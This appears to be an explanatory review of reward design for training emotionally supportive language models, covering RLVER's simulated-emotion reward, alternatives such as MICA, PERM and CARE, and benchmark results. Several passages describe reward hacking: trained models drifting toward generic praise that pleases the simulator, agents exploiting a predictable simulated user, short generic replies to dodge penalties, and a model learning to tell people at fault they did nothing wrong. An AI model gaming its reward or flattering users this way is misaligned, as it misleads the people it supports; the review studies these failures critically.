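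A conversation ends early if the score reaches 100 or falls to 0. Otherwise it runs to a limit of 10 turns, according to the main text, or 8, according to the appendix. The reward for the whole conversation is

$$r = \frac{e_T}{100}$$

where $e_T$ is the final emotion score. Rewarding the final score amounts to rewarding the change if everyone starts at the same score. The paper also mentions using the current score as a reward at each turn, but its description of the experiments has only the final one.

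Suppose the simulated person is Anna, whose emotion score starts at 40. She lost her job this morning but stayed until six to write notes for the colleague who would take over her work. Her hidden intention is to hear sincere praise for what she did. She opens by saying that they let her go, but it's fine.

The model explains how to claim unemployment benefit. The simulator rates the reply as practical but unrelated to what Anna did, and infers that she feels brushed off. It lowers her emotion score by 6 to 34 and has her answer that she knows how to fill in a form. The model then asks what the rest of her day was like. The simulator adds 4 points, and Anna mentions the notes as if they were unimportant.

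With this clue, the model replies that many people would have walked out, and that she made sure her colleagues wouldn't suffer for someone else's decision. This is what she was hoping for, so the simulator adds the full 10 points and her score reaches 48. If five more replies bring her score to 80 by the eighth turn, when the conversation ends, the reward is 0.80.

PPO compares this reward of 0.80 with a predicted reward, while GRPO compares it with the rewards of three other conversations with the same Anna. If those conversations had lower rewards, GRPO makes every reply in this one more probable, even the one about unemployment benefit that upset her. It takes many more conversations to learn that such a reply usually makes matters worse.

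Wang and colleagues used each algorithm to train two versions of the model, one that wrote out its reasoning before each reply and one that replied directly. A reasoning version received no reward if it left out the required markers around its reasoning.

### What the training improved

The table gives the results with DeepSeek-V3 as the simulated user. A conversation counts as failed if the final score is below 10. The maths, coding and instruction-following tests have fixed answers or rules, and their scores are in per cent.

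| Version | Sentient Benchmark | Failed (%) | Reached 100 (%) | Everyday chat | Maths | Coding | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 13.3 | 76 | 2 | 37.8 | 77.8 | 26.7 | 70.4 |
| PPO, direct reply | 61.7 | 23 | 24 | 53.4 | 76.2 | 33.3 | 72.3 |
| PPO, reasoning first | 79.2 | 9 | 42 | 62.1 | 76.6 | 28.0 | 68.6 |
| GRPO, direct reply | 68.3 | 10 | 26 | 49.2 | 77.4 | 30.0 | 72.1 |
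| GRPO, reasoning first | 72.0 | 10 | 34 | 53.0 | 75.2 | 29.3 | 69.7 |

Training raised the best version's score on the Sentient Benchmark from 13.3 to 79.2 and cut its failed conversations from 76% to 9%. If the test conversations started at an emotion score of 40, like the one about the events, the untrained model usually left the simulated person much worse off, and the trained model left the person much better off.

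The training did little harm to other skills. The best version lost 1.2 points in maths and 1.8 in following instructions, and gained 1.3 in coding. The maths and instruction tests each have about 500 questions, so sampling error alone is around two points. All four versions lost points in maths, but none lost more than 2.6.

Wang and colleagues describe the result as near the level of the best commercial models of the time. GPT-4o scored 79.9 on the same benchmark and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 82.4, and both are far larger. But the small model was trained on 500 scenarios of the same kind, with the same simulator, and there is no sign that the commercial models were. The everyday chat test is a fairer comparison. It uses the same kind of simulator, but the simulated people want to talk about something that interests them, or wait for the chatbot to take the lead. The trained model scored 62.1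 on this test and still failed in 30% of conversations, while GPT-4o scored 80.9. The gap between the two models was almost 19 points, compared with less than one point on the benchmark that resembled the small model's training.

Versions that reasoned before replying scored higher with both algorithms, by 17.5 points with PPO and 3.7 with GRPO. Reasoning may not explain the whole difference, because the versions that replied directly also had instructions to be brief and casual and to use interjections. This simulator may give lower scores to short, chatty replies than to longer, more careful ones, which could account for some of the 17.5 points.

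The evidence on which algorithm is better is weak. Wang and colleagues suggest that GRPO is more stable while PPO can reach higher scores, and the scores in the table are consistent with that. But on 30 test scenarios that they followed throughout training, the GRPO version with reasoning reached 83.8, compared with 79.7 for the PPO version. The paper also reports two different benchmark scores for the same GRPO version, 72.0 and 77.7. Differences of this size between single training runs don't show much.

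### A more reserved simulator

Real people are often harder to read than these simulated ones, so training with a more difficult simulator might produce a better model. Wang and colleagues built such a simulator. The ordinary simulated person may respond well to general encouragement even when it misses their hidden intention. The harder version responds well only if the model addresses what the person wants, and it reveals less about what that is.

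They measured the difference by giving both simulators the same replies at the same points in a conversation. The replies raised the ordinary simulator's score 52.4% of the time and the harder one's 33.1% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 also rated how fully the simulated people expressed their thoughts and needs, giving the ordinary simulator 78.6% and the harder one 63.6%.

They then trained new models with PPO on the harder simulator and tested every model on both.

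| Simulator used in training | Model | Score with ordinary simulator | Score with harder simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Reasoning first | 79.2 | 59.6 |
| Ordinary | Direct reply | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| Harder | Reasoning first | 66.4 | 44.7 |
| Harder | Direct reply | 19.8 | 25.9 |

The harder training produced worse models, even when the test used the harder simulator. The score of the version that replied directly rose only from 13.3 before training to 19.8 on the ordinary test.

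Wang and colleagues suggest that a strict and reserved simulator gives a weak model too little to learn from. The untrained model already failed 76% of the time with the ordinary simulator. If nearly all its replies to the harder one drive the score towards 0, the rewards are too similar to separate slightly better replies from worse ones. The explanation also fits the finding that the reasoning model trained on the harder simulator became worse at offering solutions, probably because few of its conversations got far enough for the simulated person to welcome a suggestion. One way to test the explanation would be to train a model on the ordinary simulator first and then switch to the harder one, which should help if the only problem is a lack of useful feedback early in training.

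The top row of the table matters more for using such a model. The best model scored almost 20 points lower when the simulated people were more reserved and insisted on what they wanted. Anna, who says "it's fine", is more like those people than the ones in the ordinary simulator.

### More praise, little advice

DeepSeek-V3 also labelled the strategies in the models' replies at different stages of training. Praise became much more common, as did a category called deep empathy, which rose about eightfold in the PPO version with reasoning. Analysis of the problem and advice tailored to the person's situation stayed rare. Early in training, almost every strategy lowered the simulated person's mood on average. By the end, praise and deep empathy clearly raised it. Advice at first lowered mood by about 4 points each time, but in the PPO version with reasoning it came to raise it, so that model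 may have learned when advice was welcome.

One of the printed conversations illustrates the new style. The simulated person put forward an idea at work, and their boss cut them off and said it lacked depth. The person's hidden intention is to receive praise and feel supported. The PPO version with reasoning tells the person that they showed courage and leadership. The version that replies directly offers to help polish the idea in a document. When the person says it would feel even better to hear that somebody believes in them, it offers to polish the document some more. Judged by the hidden intention, the version with reasoning better identified what the person wanted, though neither version had enough information to tell whether the idea was good.

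Wang and colleagues take the shift as a sign of genuine empathy, but their deep empathy category is broad. It includes working out what someone hasn't said, which requires theory of mind, but also agreeing with the person's view and telling a story from the supporter's own life, which a language model has to invent. The paper doesn't report these separately. The model that replies directly even suggests going out to eat, which makes sense only because its instructions cast it as a friend.

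It is also odd that the model rarely gives advice or analysis, since half of the 500 simulated people secretly want advice, analysis or help reflecting on what happened. If it still scores 79.2 on a similar mix of people, many of them must be content with something else. The labels may exaggerate the mismatch, since the advice category excludes general suggestions that would suit anyone. But the pattern fits Wang and colleagues' description of the ordinary simulator as open to general encouragement, which means a model can do well with it without finding out what each person wants.

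### Whether a simulated emotion is a verifiable reward

The V in RLVER stands for "verifiable". Wang and colleagues argue that the scores are verifiable because they are deterministic and each one follows from reasoning steps that anyone can read. The version they published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine learning conference, still describes the scores as deterministic.

A deterministic score is always the same for the same conversation, but it can still be wrong. The written reasoning is more useful, because a researcher can see why Anna's score fell and object if the reason is bad. But during training, nobody reads the reasoning and no rule checks it.

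An emotion score depends on which model plays the person, whereas a reward for adding up the primes below 20 is the same whichever computer checks the sum. Claude 3.7 with reasoning turned on averaged 61.3 when DeepSeek-V3 played the simulated people and 74.3 when Gemini 2.5 did. Neither number is the correct one, because there is no real person whose mood it could match.

Still, the emotion score is more constrained than a general impression of how kind a reply sounds. The persona, hidden intention and list of reactions are fixed before the conversation begins, so the simulator applies something like a rubric written for one person. The simulator is best described as a learned judge with unusually detailed instructions. Other researchers use "verifiable" more strictly. *Echo-N1* (2025), which trains a model for empathetic companionship, treats the task as non-verifiable and uses learned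 reward models. *OdysSim* (2026), which trains models to simulate human behaviour, also describes judge-based rewards as often non-verifiable.

Part of the task could have a strictly verifiable reward. Each simulated person has one of eight known intentions, so the model could guess the person's intention after the conversation, and a fixed rule could check the answer. This would reward the model for inferring the intention, but not for comforting the person.

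Calling the reward "verifiable" matters because people expect a verifiable reward to be hard to cheat. Wang and colleagues give several reasons to think their models didn't cheat. The simulated people want different things, so no single trick should please them all. The models also didn't raise their scores just by writing more. The PPO version with reasoning wrote less at first than the version without, and its replies grew longer only after its scores had risen. The GRPO version with reasoning wrote less than its counterpart for most of training. Advice and analysis, which Wang and colleagues regard as low-effort shortcuts, stayed rare. A language model also rated the trained models higher than the untrained one on five skills, including insight and depth of empathy.

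The argument about length makes one common form of reward hacking unlikely, but it doesn't rule out others, and short replies can also be a form of hacking. In some of the *OdysSim* experiments, the judge subtracted points for mistakes, and the model learned to give short, generic replies with less to criticize.

The variety of the simulated people should prevent crude tricks, such as giving everyone the same compliment. It protects less against a generally warm and admiring manner, because the ordinary simulator may reward that regardless of what the simulated person wants. The rarity of advice doesn't rule out a shortcut either, because with this simulator the shortcut may be praise. Wang and colleagues call the ratings of the five skills external and objective, but another language model produces them, and its criteria for empathy favor the same validating style that the simulator rewards.

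A more basic problem is that DeepSeek-V3 played the simulated people in both training and testing. If it responds too favorably to a certain phrase, a model that discovers the phrase will earn more reward in training and then a better score on the test. *LOGIGEN* (2026), which generates practice tasks for AI agents, reports a similar problem in agents trained to carry out tasks for simulated users played by DeepSeek-V3.2. An agent trained with a simulator whose answers varied very little earned higher rewards, and earned them sooner, than an agent trained with a more varied simulator. Its performance then declined in tests where GPT-4.1 played the user, but not in tests with DeepSeek-V3.2. Those agents were carrying out tasks, not consoling anyone, but the result casts doubt on the claim that deterministic scores protect against hacking, because the more predictable simulator was easier to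 exploit.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, repeated RLVER's training with a different simulator, Qwen3.6. They also had a judge rate whole conversations without seeing the person's hidden intention or emotion score. Its ratings largely agreed with the emotion scores (a correlation of 0.76), but the judge was also Qwen3.6 and could read the simulated person's reactions. They also found that training on RLVER's own mix of simulated people made a model more willing to tell people who were at fault that they had done nothing wrong, which checking the length of the replies would not have revealed.

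## Other ways to score relief of distress

RLVER's single reward at the end of a conversation can't show which replies helped. Suppose a model has two short conversations with the same simulated user, Anna, whose emotion score starts at 40 each time.

In the first, which I'll label the praise conversation, the model tells her how strong she is and her score jumps to 70. It then sends a list of job sites, which lowers the score to 60, and its last reply changes nothing. In the second, the question conversation, the model asks what her manager said when he let her go. This upsets her and her score falls to 30, but she begins to talk about it, and the next two replies raise the score to 45 and then 60. (SAGE allows a change of at most 10 points per reply. The jumps here are larger to keep the conversations short.)

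| Conversation | Start | After reply 1 | After reply 2 | After reply 3 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 40 | 70 | 60 | 60 | 0.6 |
| Question | 40 | 30 | 45 | 60 | 0.6 |

Both conversations get a reward of 0.6, and the changes in each add up to 20. If GRPO compares them only with each other, every advantage is zero. If the group also contains two conversations with a reward of 0.3, all six replies above get an advantage of 1, including the list of job sites.

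Scoring only the end of a conversation predates RLVER. In *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (2024), a language model reads ten conversations, each with the person's ratings of their negative emotion from 1 to 5 before and after it, and then predicts the final rating for another conversation. An earlier paper, *Facilitating Multi-turn Emotional Support Conversation with Positive Emotion Elicitation* (2023), scores individual turns. It compares the positive emotion in a reply with that in the person's next message, and penalizes ups and downs less at the start of a conversation than near its end. Anna's early dip would therefore lower the score less than the same dip on the last turn.

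### Comparing replies to the same message

Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, score each reply against other replies the model could have given at the same turn, rather than comparing whole conversations. Their system, LUSTER, does practical tasks such as booking a hotel. It writes several candidate replies to a message, and a simulated user reacts to each with one of seven emotions. A positive emotion counts as 1, a neutral one as 0 and a negative one as -1. Applying GRPO's formula to these values gives the emotion advantage, $E$. One candidate, picked at random, then continues the conversation. If every candidate produces the same kind of emotion, the system discards the comparison.

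The two first replies to Anna suit this method because both answer the same opening message. If 70 counts as positive and 30 as negative, the praise gets 1 and the question gets -1. By the second turn, Anna has said different things in the two conversations and is in a different mood in each. LUSTER would compare each second reply with new alternatives written for the same point in its conversation, so a poor first reply wouldn't lower the score of a good second one.

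A user can be pleased with a booking that is wrong, so Feng and colleagues add a second reward:

$$R = E + \rho S$$

$S$ estimates how much higher than expected the chance of completing the whole task is after a reply, and $\rho$ is the weight given to $S$. The test used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters in 3,000 simulated conversations. Sentiment is the average value of the user's emotions, from -1 to 1, and the last column gives the rate at which replies left out or invented details.

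| Training | Task success (%) | Sentiment | Detail errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, with emotion labels | 54.7 | 0.342 | 1.50 |
| Adding the emotion reward | 49.0 | 0.404 | 2.19 |
| Adding the task reward | 56.9 | 0.339 | 1.89 |
| Adding both | 58.0 | 0.352 | 1.71 |

The emotion reward alone produced the happiest users and the fewest completed tasks. But the same reward raised task success from 47.5% to 49.8% in a 4-billion-parameter Phi model.

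People who tried the Llama system rated their mood afterwards at 4.22 out of 5, compared with 4.05 for a version without emotion training. Feng and colleagues report statistical significance only for the comparison with an older system, so this difference may be due to chance. The two versions differed more clearly in behaviour, with the full system asking clarifying questions in 72.7% of cases and the other version in 53.1%.

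The main drawback of using the emotion advantage with someone in distress is that it accounts for only the next turn. It penalises the question to Anna, even though that question may be the reason she talks. In a booking system, the task reward accounts for longer-term effects, but consoling someone has no equivalent of a completed booking to reward.

### Simulating what happens next

Yang, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Emotional Support Conversations in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, score a reply by how the conversation might continue after it. In their method, RLFF-ESC, several language models simulate possible continuations and score them. Yang and colleagues train a reward model on these scores, then use it to score replies while training the support model. The support model also writes out its reasoning before replying.

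A score of this kind estimates

$$V(c, y) = \mathbb{E}[\text{outcome} \mid c, y]$$

which is the outcome to expect after conversation $c$ and reply $y$. Suppose three simulated continuations of the praise end with Anna at 60, 50 and 55, while three continuations of the question end at 60, 70 and 65. The averages are 55 and 65, so the question gets the higher score although it upset her at first. Averaging also protects against luck. One good ending may owe more to a later reply than to the first.

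EmoLLM also has the model predict the user's reactions up to three steps ahead. RLFF-ESC uses separate simulations for the forecast, so the model has less opportunity to simply predict that its own replies will work.

Yang and colleagues report that their trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B achieved better goal completion and response quality than existing methods on two public datasets of support conversations. But the method depends on how realistic its simulated futures are. If simulated people always open up after a painful question, the model will learn to ask such questions even of people who would close the chat. The reward model's predictions may also become unreliable when training leads the support model to write replies unlike those in the simulations.

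### Spreading credit over several turns

*MICA* keeps the conversations that actually took place and divides the credit among their replies. It trains the model in *EMPA*, a test environment that Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) built from real conversations. They used a language model to pick out passages where someone needed support, and a manual check of 200 samples found it 91% accurate. From these passages, they generated simulated people with memories, a current crisis and different degrees of resistance to help.

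EMPA measures whether support meets a particular person's needs over a whole conversation. One language model plays the person, a second judges each reply, and a third steers the interaction. The judge tracks three needs: to understand the situation (cognitive), to have one's feelings recognised (affective), and to regain the ability to act (proactive). In EMPA, a long and clever analysis of Anna's former employer can count as a step in the wrong direction if she mainly needs someone to notice that she is ashamed, even though it might score highly for effort on most scales.

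If $x$, $y$ and $z$ are the unmet needs and $\phi$ is their distance from zero, MICA's reward for reply $t$ is

$$r_t = \phi_{t-1} - \phi_t, \qquad \phi_t = \sqrt{x_t^2 + y_t^2 + z_t^2}$$

To include later effects, it also calculates a return, which adds the rewards of all later replies at a discount:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

with $\gamma = 0.95$. It compares each return with the returns at the same turn in other conversations that began from the same scenario. It compares each immediate reward with those of all replies in all those conversations. The average of the two results is the advantage that training uses.

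The emotion scores from the two conversations can stand in for the three needs, with $\phi$ as the distance from 100. If they are the only conversations in the group, the calculation gives:

| Reply | Immediate reward | Return | Advantage at same turn | Advantage among all replies | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise 1 | 30 | 20.5 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 1.30 |
| Praise 2 | -10 | -10.0 | -1.00 | -1.14 | -1.07 |
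| Praise 3 | 0 | 0.0 | -1.00 | -0.46 | -0.73 |
| Question 1 | -10 | 17.8 | -1.00 | -1.14 | -1.07 |
| Question 2 | 15 | 29.3 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Question 3 | 15 | 15.0 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.78 |

The job sites now lose credit, and the two replies that helped Anna recover gain it. The painful question has a return of 17.8, close to the 20.5 for the praise, because the return includes the recovery that followed. But its advantage is still strongly negative. This is a known drawback of dividing by the standard deviation. With two conversations, one return always becomes 1 and the other -1, however close they are. MICA's four conversations make this less extreme.

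The comparison at each turn also ignores where the person started. The second reply in the question conversation has the highest return partly because Anna was at 30 and had more room to improve. Comparing replies from the same starting point would require generating several replies at every turn, and the number of conversations would grow exponentially. MICA avoids this growth by allowing some unfair comparisons.

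The MICA team used 727 scenarios and, during training, replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro, EMPA's usual model for all three roles, with the cheaper Qwen3-235B. The table gives EMPA scores. The two middle columns show REINFORCE++ with the same reward, added up over the whole conversation in the first and applied to each reply in the second.

| Model | Untrained | Whole conversation | Each reply | MICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
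| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 | 31.7 | 50.3 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 33.6 | 36.9 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.5 | 57.2 | 62.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.9 | 74.2 | 78.3 | 84.2 |

This is good evidence that credit assignment matters, because all three methods start from the same judgements but distribute them differently. Scoring each reply produced most of the benefit for the Qwen2.5 model, but for the Qwen3 models MICA's combination added at least as much again. Using MiniMax-M2.5 or GLM-4.7 as the training judge instead changed the final EMPA scores by at most 2.7 points.

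The gains outside EMPA were much smaller. The Qwen2.5 model improved by 2.7 points on EmoBench and by 1.3 on the original EQ-Bench, an older test of emotional reasoning. EMPA supplied both the training environment and the main test, and three of the people who built it also worked on MICA. The team names MICA's dependence on detailed feedback after every reply as a key limitation, because that feedback is hard to get outside a simulator.

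### Scoring both sides of a reply

A rise in Anna's mood doesn't show that the model understood her. The praise that raised her mood to 70 might have come from a model that didn't understand why she was upset. To try to catch such cases, *PERM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) scores the supporter's understanding as well as the other person's reaction.

They take the idea from the Empathy Cycle, a theory that the psychologist Godfrey Barrett-Lennard published in 1981. (The questionnaire used to check SAGE is also named after him.) The theory describes empathy as three steps between two people. First, in resonation, the supporter takes in what the other person is going through. Then, in expression, the supporter conveys that understanding. Finally, in reception, the other person notices the response and feels understood, or doesn't. Anna's father completes the first step when he sees that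 she is frightened, but he fails at the second because his nine job adverts don't show her that he noticed.

PERM has the model write an analysis of the person's state and then a reply. GPT-4o-mini scores the analysis for resonation and the reply for expression. It also takes the distressed person's side and scores the reply for reception. The scores run from 0 to 1, and PERM combines them with a harmonic mean:

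$$r_{\text{empathy}} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{r_{\text{resonation}}} + \dfrac{1}{r_{\text{expression}}} + \dfrac{1}{r_{\text{reception}}}}$$

If the warm praise scores 1 for expression, 1 for reception and 0.25 for resonation, the ordinary mean is 0.75 and the harmonic mean is 0.5. The harmonic mean is more sensitive to low scores, so a charming reply can't fully make up for a misunderstanding.

A fourth score, $b$, takes the view of a bystander and falls when the reply is repetitive, unclear or flattering. The full reward is

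$$r = r_{\text{empathy}} + 0.5\,(b - 1)$$

so a bystander score of 0.5 would cut the reward for the praise from 0.5 to 0.25.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 3,000 examples and tested it on EQ-Bench 3, which Samuel Paech released in 2025. The test measures emotional intelligence in difficult social situations through role-plays and analyses of conversations. A language model rates seven qualities from 0 to 20, including depth of insight, warmth and practical skill with emotions, and gives an overall score out of 100.

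Training raised the overall score from 60.1 to 66.6. A model trained with a general-purpose reward model reached 62.3, and the published RLVER model, which was trained on different data, scored 61.8. Wang and colleagues then retrained the model, leaving out one part of the reward each time.

| Version | Overall | Warmth | Practical skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 66.6 | 12.7 | 13.4 |
| Without resonation | 62.3 | 11.8 | 12.6 |
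| Without expression | 66.2 | 12.1 | 13.6 |
| Without reception | 65.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Without the bystander | 64.9 | 13.1 | 12.5 |

Scoring the analysis had by far the largest effect, while scoring how warmly the reply expressed it added almost nothing overall. Without the bystander, the model became warmer but less skilful in practice, as one would expect if it had started to please the judge.

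In a study with 68 participants, people generally preferred PERM to the untrained model. The comparison with the general-purpose reward model was less clear. People chose PERM as more empathetic 50% of the time on ordinary emotional conversations and 66.7% of the time on EQ-Bench 3 scenarios.

PERM trains on single replies, so the fall in Anna's mood from 70 to 60 after the praise would not affect its training. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and a later retest suggests it matters. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, which introduces the next method, found that PERM scored higher than the untrained model on EQ-Bench 3 under all three judges. On RLVER's Sentient Benchmark, where the model has to keep a conversation going, PERM scored about as poorly as the untrained model under two judges and worse under the third.

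### A rubric that changes with the conversation

MICA allows for changes in a person's remaining needs, while PERM applies the same standards to every reply. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* introduces CARE, which writes a new rubric at each turn. Every rubric covers EMPA's cognitive, affective and proactive dimensions, but their weights and the detailed criteria depend on what the person has said so far.

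For a reply that the judge gives a score $s_{d,i}$ on criterion $i$ of dimension $d$, the reward is

$$r = \sum_d w_d \cdot \frac{1}{n_d} \sum_{i=1}^{n_d} s_{d,i}$$

where $w_d$ is the weight of the dimension and $n_d$ is its number of criteria. In one of the team's examples, a parent blames himself or herself for a son's withdrawal, and the rubric weights are 0.30 cognitive, 0.45 affective and 0.25 proactive. In another, someone has a leaking pipe and an unhelpful brother, and the affective and proactive weights change places. Suppose the list of job sites scores 0.5 for the cognitive dimension, 0.2 for the affective and 0.9 for the proactive. It would earn 0.465 with the first set of weights and 0.605 with the second. The same list could be unwelcome on Anna's second message and useful a week later.

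A separate model with 8 billion parameters, a version of Qwen3, writes the rubrics. The CARE team trained it in two stages.

First, it learned by supervised fine-tuning from 1,500 examples. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the rubrics in these examples from real support conversations, using labels for the strategies in the human supporter's reply. Two other models checked the rubrics, and the team kept only those that passed both checks and led to nearly the same score.

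The second stage used 2,800 pairs of replies, in which three people had voted on the better one. The rubric writer saw the conversation but not the replies, and earned more if its rubric favoured the reply people preferred:

$$r_{\text{preference}} = \sum_d w_d \cdot \frac{1}{n_d} \sum_{i=1}^{n_d} \tanh\left(\frac{s^{+}_{d,i} - s^{-}_{d,i}}{0.7}\right)$$

Here $s^{+}$ is the score of the preferred reply and $s^{-}$ is the score of the other. The $\tanh$ function flattens large gaps, so no single criterion can dominate. Training also gave smaller rewards for using the right format and for weights that matched the strategies in the preferred reply.

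The team then froze the rubric writer while training the support model. At each turn, the rubric writer produces one rubric, which DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses to score all six candidate replies. This score replaces the original reward in RLVER or MICA, and the rest of each method stays the same.

The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The team ran MICA again itself, and each score is the average of three runs.

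| Test | Judge | Untrained | PERM | RLVER | MICA | MICA with CARE | RLVER with CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentient Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.1 | 9.6 | 46.5 | 79.0 | 87.4 | 91.4 |
| Sentient Benchmark | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.6 | 9.3 | 53.1 | 83.5 | 97.8 | 98.9 |
| Sentient Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | 31.9 | 27.3 | 65.0 | 82.5 | 94.8 | 96.5 |
| EQ-Bench 3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 42.5 | 49.1 | 44.2 | 51.5 | 57.5 | 55.9 |
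| EQ-Bench 3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4 | 47.1 | 44.0 | 51.9 | 58.8 | 59.6 |
| EQ-Bench 3 | GPT-5.5 | 32.1 | 34.9 | 32.0 | 35.1 | 37.6 | 37.7 |
| EMPA | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15.4 | 17.2 | 26.1 | 52.1 | 94.8 | 95.8 |
| EMPA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0 | 14.5 | 14.7 | 28.1 | 81.2 | 83.5 |
| EMPA | GPT-5.5 | 23.0 | 17.3 | 19.2 | 25.4 | 36.7 | 38.4 |

CARE improved both methods on every test and under every judge. This consistency is the result's main strength, because DeepSeek models scored the training replies and wrote the first rubrics, and a DeepSeek judge alone might have favoured the style those models reward.

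The size of the improvement is less certain. The largest gains are on EMPA, which scores support on the same three dimensions that CARE's rubrics use. On EQ-Bench 3, which divides emotional intelligence differently, the better CARE version beat MICA by 2.6 to 7.7 points. The EMPA gains also vary widely by judge. RLVER with CARE gets a close to perfect score when DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the judge, but 38.4 when GPT-5.5 is.

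MICA may also have been at a disadvantage. It scored 28.1 on EMPA in the rerun, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, but the original MICA paper reported 58.2 for the same base model. The untrained model scored about 16 in both papers, so a difference in scoring probably doesn't explain the gap. The rerun may have trained the model less effectively.

CARE's models were also less warm than MICA's under all three judges. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, they scored 8.2 and 7.8 out of 20 for warmth on EQ-Bench 3, below both MICA (10.6) and the untrained model (9.7). The team takes this as a sign that CARE improves the substance of support more than its style. Less warmth may be acceptable for Anna if she gets a better question, but some people are looking for warmth.

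To find out which parts of CARE mattered, the team changed the reward used with RLVER and repeated the Sentient Benchmark with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Full CARE rubric | 91.4 |
| Equal weights for the three dimensions | 64.2 |
| The same six criteria at every turn | 41.6 |
| Rubric writer without the preference stage | 28.2 |
| MICA's reward model | 22.9 |

With fixed criteria, the model scored below ordinary RLVER's 46.5, so a rubric is not automatically better than an emotion score. Criteria written for the particular moment seem to matter more than the weights. The last row is puzzling because MICA scored 79.0 with its own training method. Perhaps its reward works well only when MICA also divides the credit.

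The rubrics agreed only modestly with people. On 166 pairs of replies held back from training, the rubrics favoured the reply people preferred in 59.4% of cases, the other in 29.1%, and neither in the rest. Rubrics from the untrained Qwen3 model favoured the preferred reply in 49.3%. A model can evidently reach a near-perfect benchmark score when trained on a reward that often disagrees with human judgement.

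In a small blind study, fifteen annotators with a background in psychology compared single replies from three models. Leaving out ties, they chose RLVER with CARE 51.5% of the time, ordinary RLVER 24.6% and MICA 23.9%. MICA's large lead over RLVER on the benchmarks disappeared when people judged single replies. Credit assignment may mostly improve how a conversation develops, which this study couldn't measure, or the benchmarks may exaggerate MICA's advantage.

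The evidence that priorities change with the stage of a conversation is also limited. After preference training, affective criteria had the greatest average weight early on, and cognitive criteria overtook them at about turn 8. But the training conversations lasted only 8 turns, so the support model was trained almost entirely on the first phase. Proactive criteria had less weight than the others on average, though they had the most in individual cases such as the leaking pipe. The weights also varied with the person's emotions, which may matter more than the number of turns.

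CARE's reward scores the reply as written and, unlike RLVER's, does not directly count the simulated person's reaction. The question that upset Anna could therefore earn a high score, which is useful if she needed someone to ask it. The drawback is that a reply that meets every criterion but doesn't comfort her would also earn a high score.

### Who judges, and when

| Design | Who judges | When | Error it removes or reduces | Error it leaves |
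|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVER | Simulated person | At the end | Rewarding kind words that leave the person no better | Gives good and bad replies the same credit |
| Emotion advantage | Simulated user | After each candidate reply | Blaming a reply for a bad start | Penalises replies that help only later |
| RLFF-ESC | Language models that simulate the future, then a trained reward model | For each reply, looking ahead | Missing delayed benefits | Depends on realistic futures and accurate predictions |
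| MICA | Judge that tracks three needs | After each reply, adding later effects | Giving every reply equal credit | Compares replies made in different situations |
| PERM | Language model that takes the supporter's, the distressed person's and a bystander's side | After a single reply | Rewarding a pleasing reply based on a misunderstanding | Ignores the rest of the conversation |
| CARE | Language model with a new rubric for each turn | After each candidate reply | Applying the same priorities at every stage | Doesn't count the person's reaction, and the rubric may be wrong |

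## Making another's welfare part of the agent's own reward

RLVER's reward consists only of the simulated person's mood, so the model has no competing goal of its own. If an agent also had a task to finish or a price to negotiate, would knowing that someone was in distress be enough to make it help, or would the distress also have to reduce its own reward?

A simple way to build in that cost is to write the reward as

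$$R = R_{\text{own}} + w R_{\text{other}}$$

where $w$ is the weight on the other's welfare. Suppose Ben could spend the evening on Anna's benefit claim, which would cost him 2 and be worth 6 to her. Helping changes his reward by $6w - 2$, so it pays once $w$ is above 1/3. If $w$ is 0, he has no reason to help, however well he understands her, unless he expects something in return. But knowledge still matters when $w$ is high, because if Anna has already sent the form, his evening is wasted.

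### Agents that must keep a partner fed

*Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) tested this with agents that have to keep themselves fed. Each agent is a small neural network, not a language model, and learns from scratch by PPO to choose among a few actions.

The set-up follows experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, has food, and its partner has none. At each step, the possessor eats or passes food to the partner. A fed agent that gets no food has a 10% chance of becoming hungry, and the episode ends if either agent stays hungry for ten steps.

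The possessor's reward is the fall in its drive, a number that measures how far its body is from the state it needs. Yoshida and Man compared four versions:

- The possessor's drive depends only on its own hunger.
- The possessor also observes whether the partner is hungry.
- The possessor can't observe the partner, but half the partner's drive counts towards its own. Yoshida and Man call this coupling.
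- The possessor both observes the partner and is coupled to it.

The drive is about 0.05 for a fed agent and 3.00 for a hungry one, by the formula in their follow-up, *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025). If the possessor is fed and the partner is hungry, passing food lowers the partner's drive by about 2.94, which adds $2.94w$ to the possessor's reward. It also gives the possessor a 10% risk of hunger, which lowers its reward by 0.29 on average. Looking one step ahead, the possessor gains from passing food if $w$ is above 0.1, and Yoshida and Man set it at 0.5.

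Helping arose only with coupling. Without it, the possessor rarely passed food, and seeing the partner's hunger made no real difference. A coupled possessor that couldn't see its partner passed food very often, apparently to be safe. One that could see its partner was more likely to pass food when the partner was hungry.

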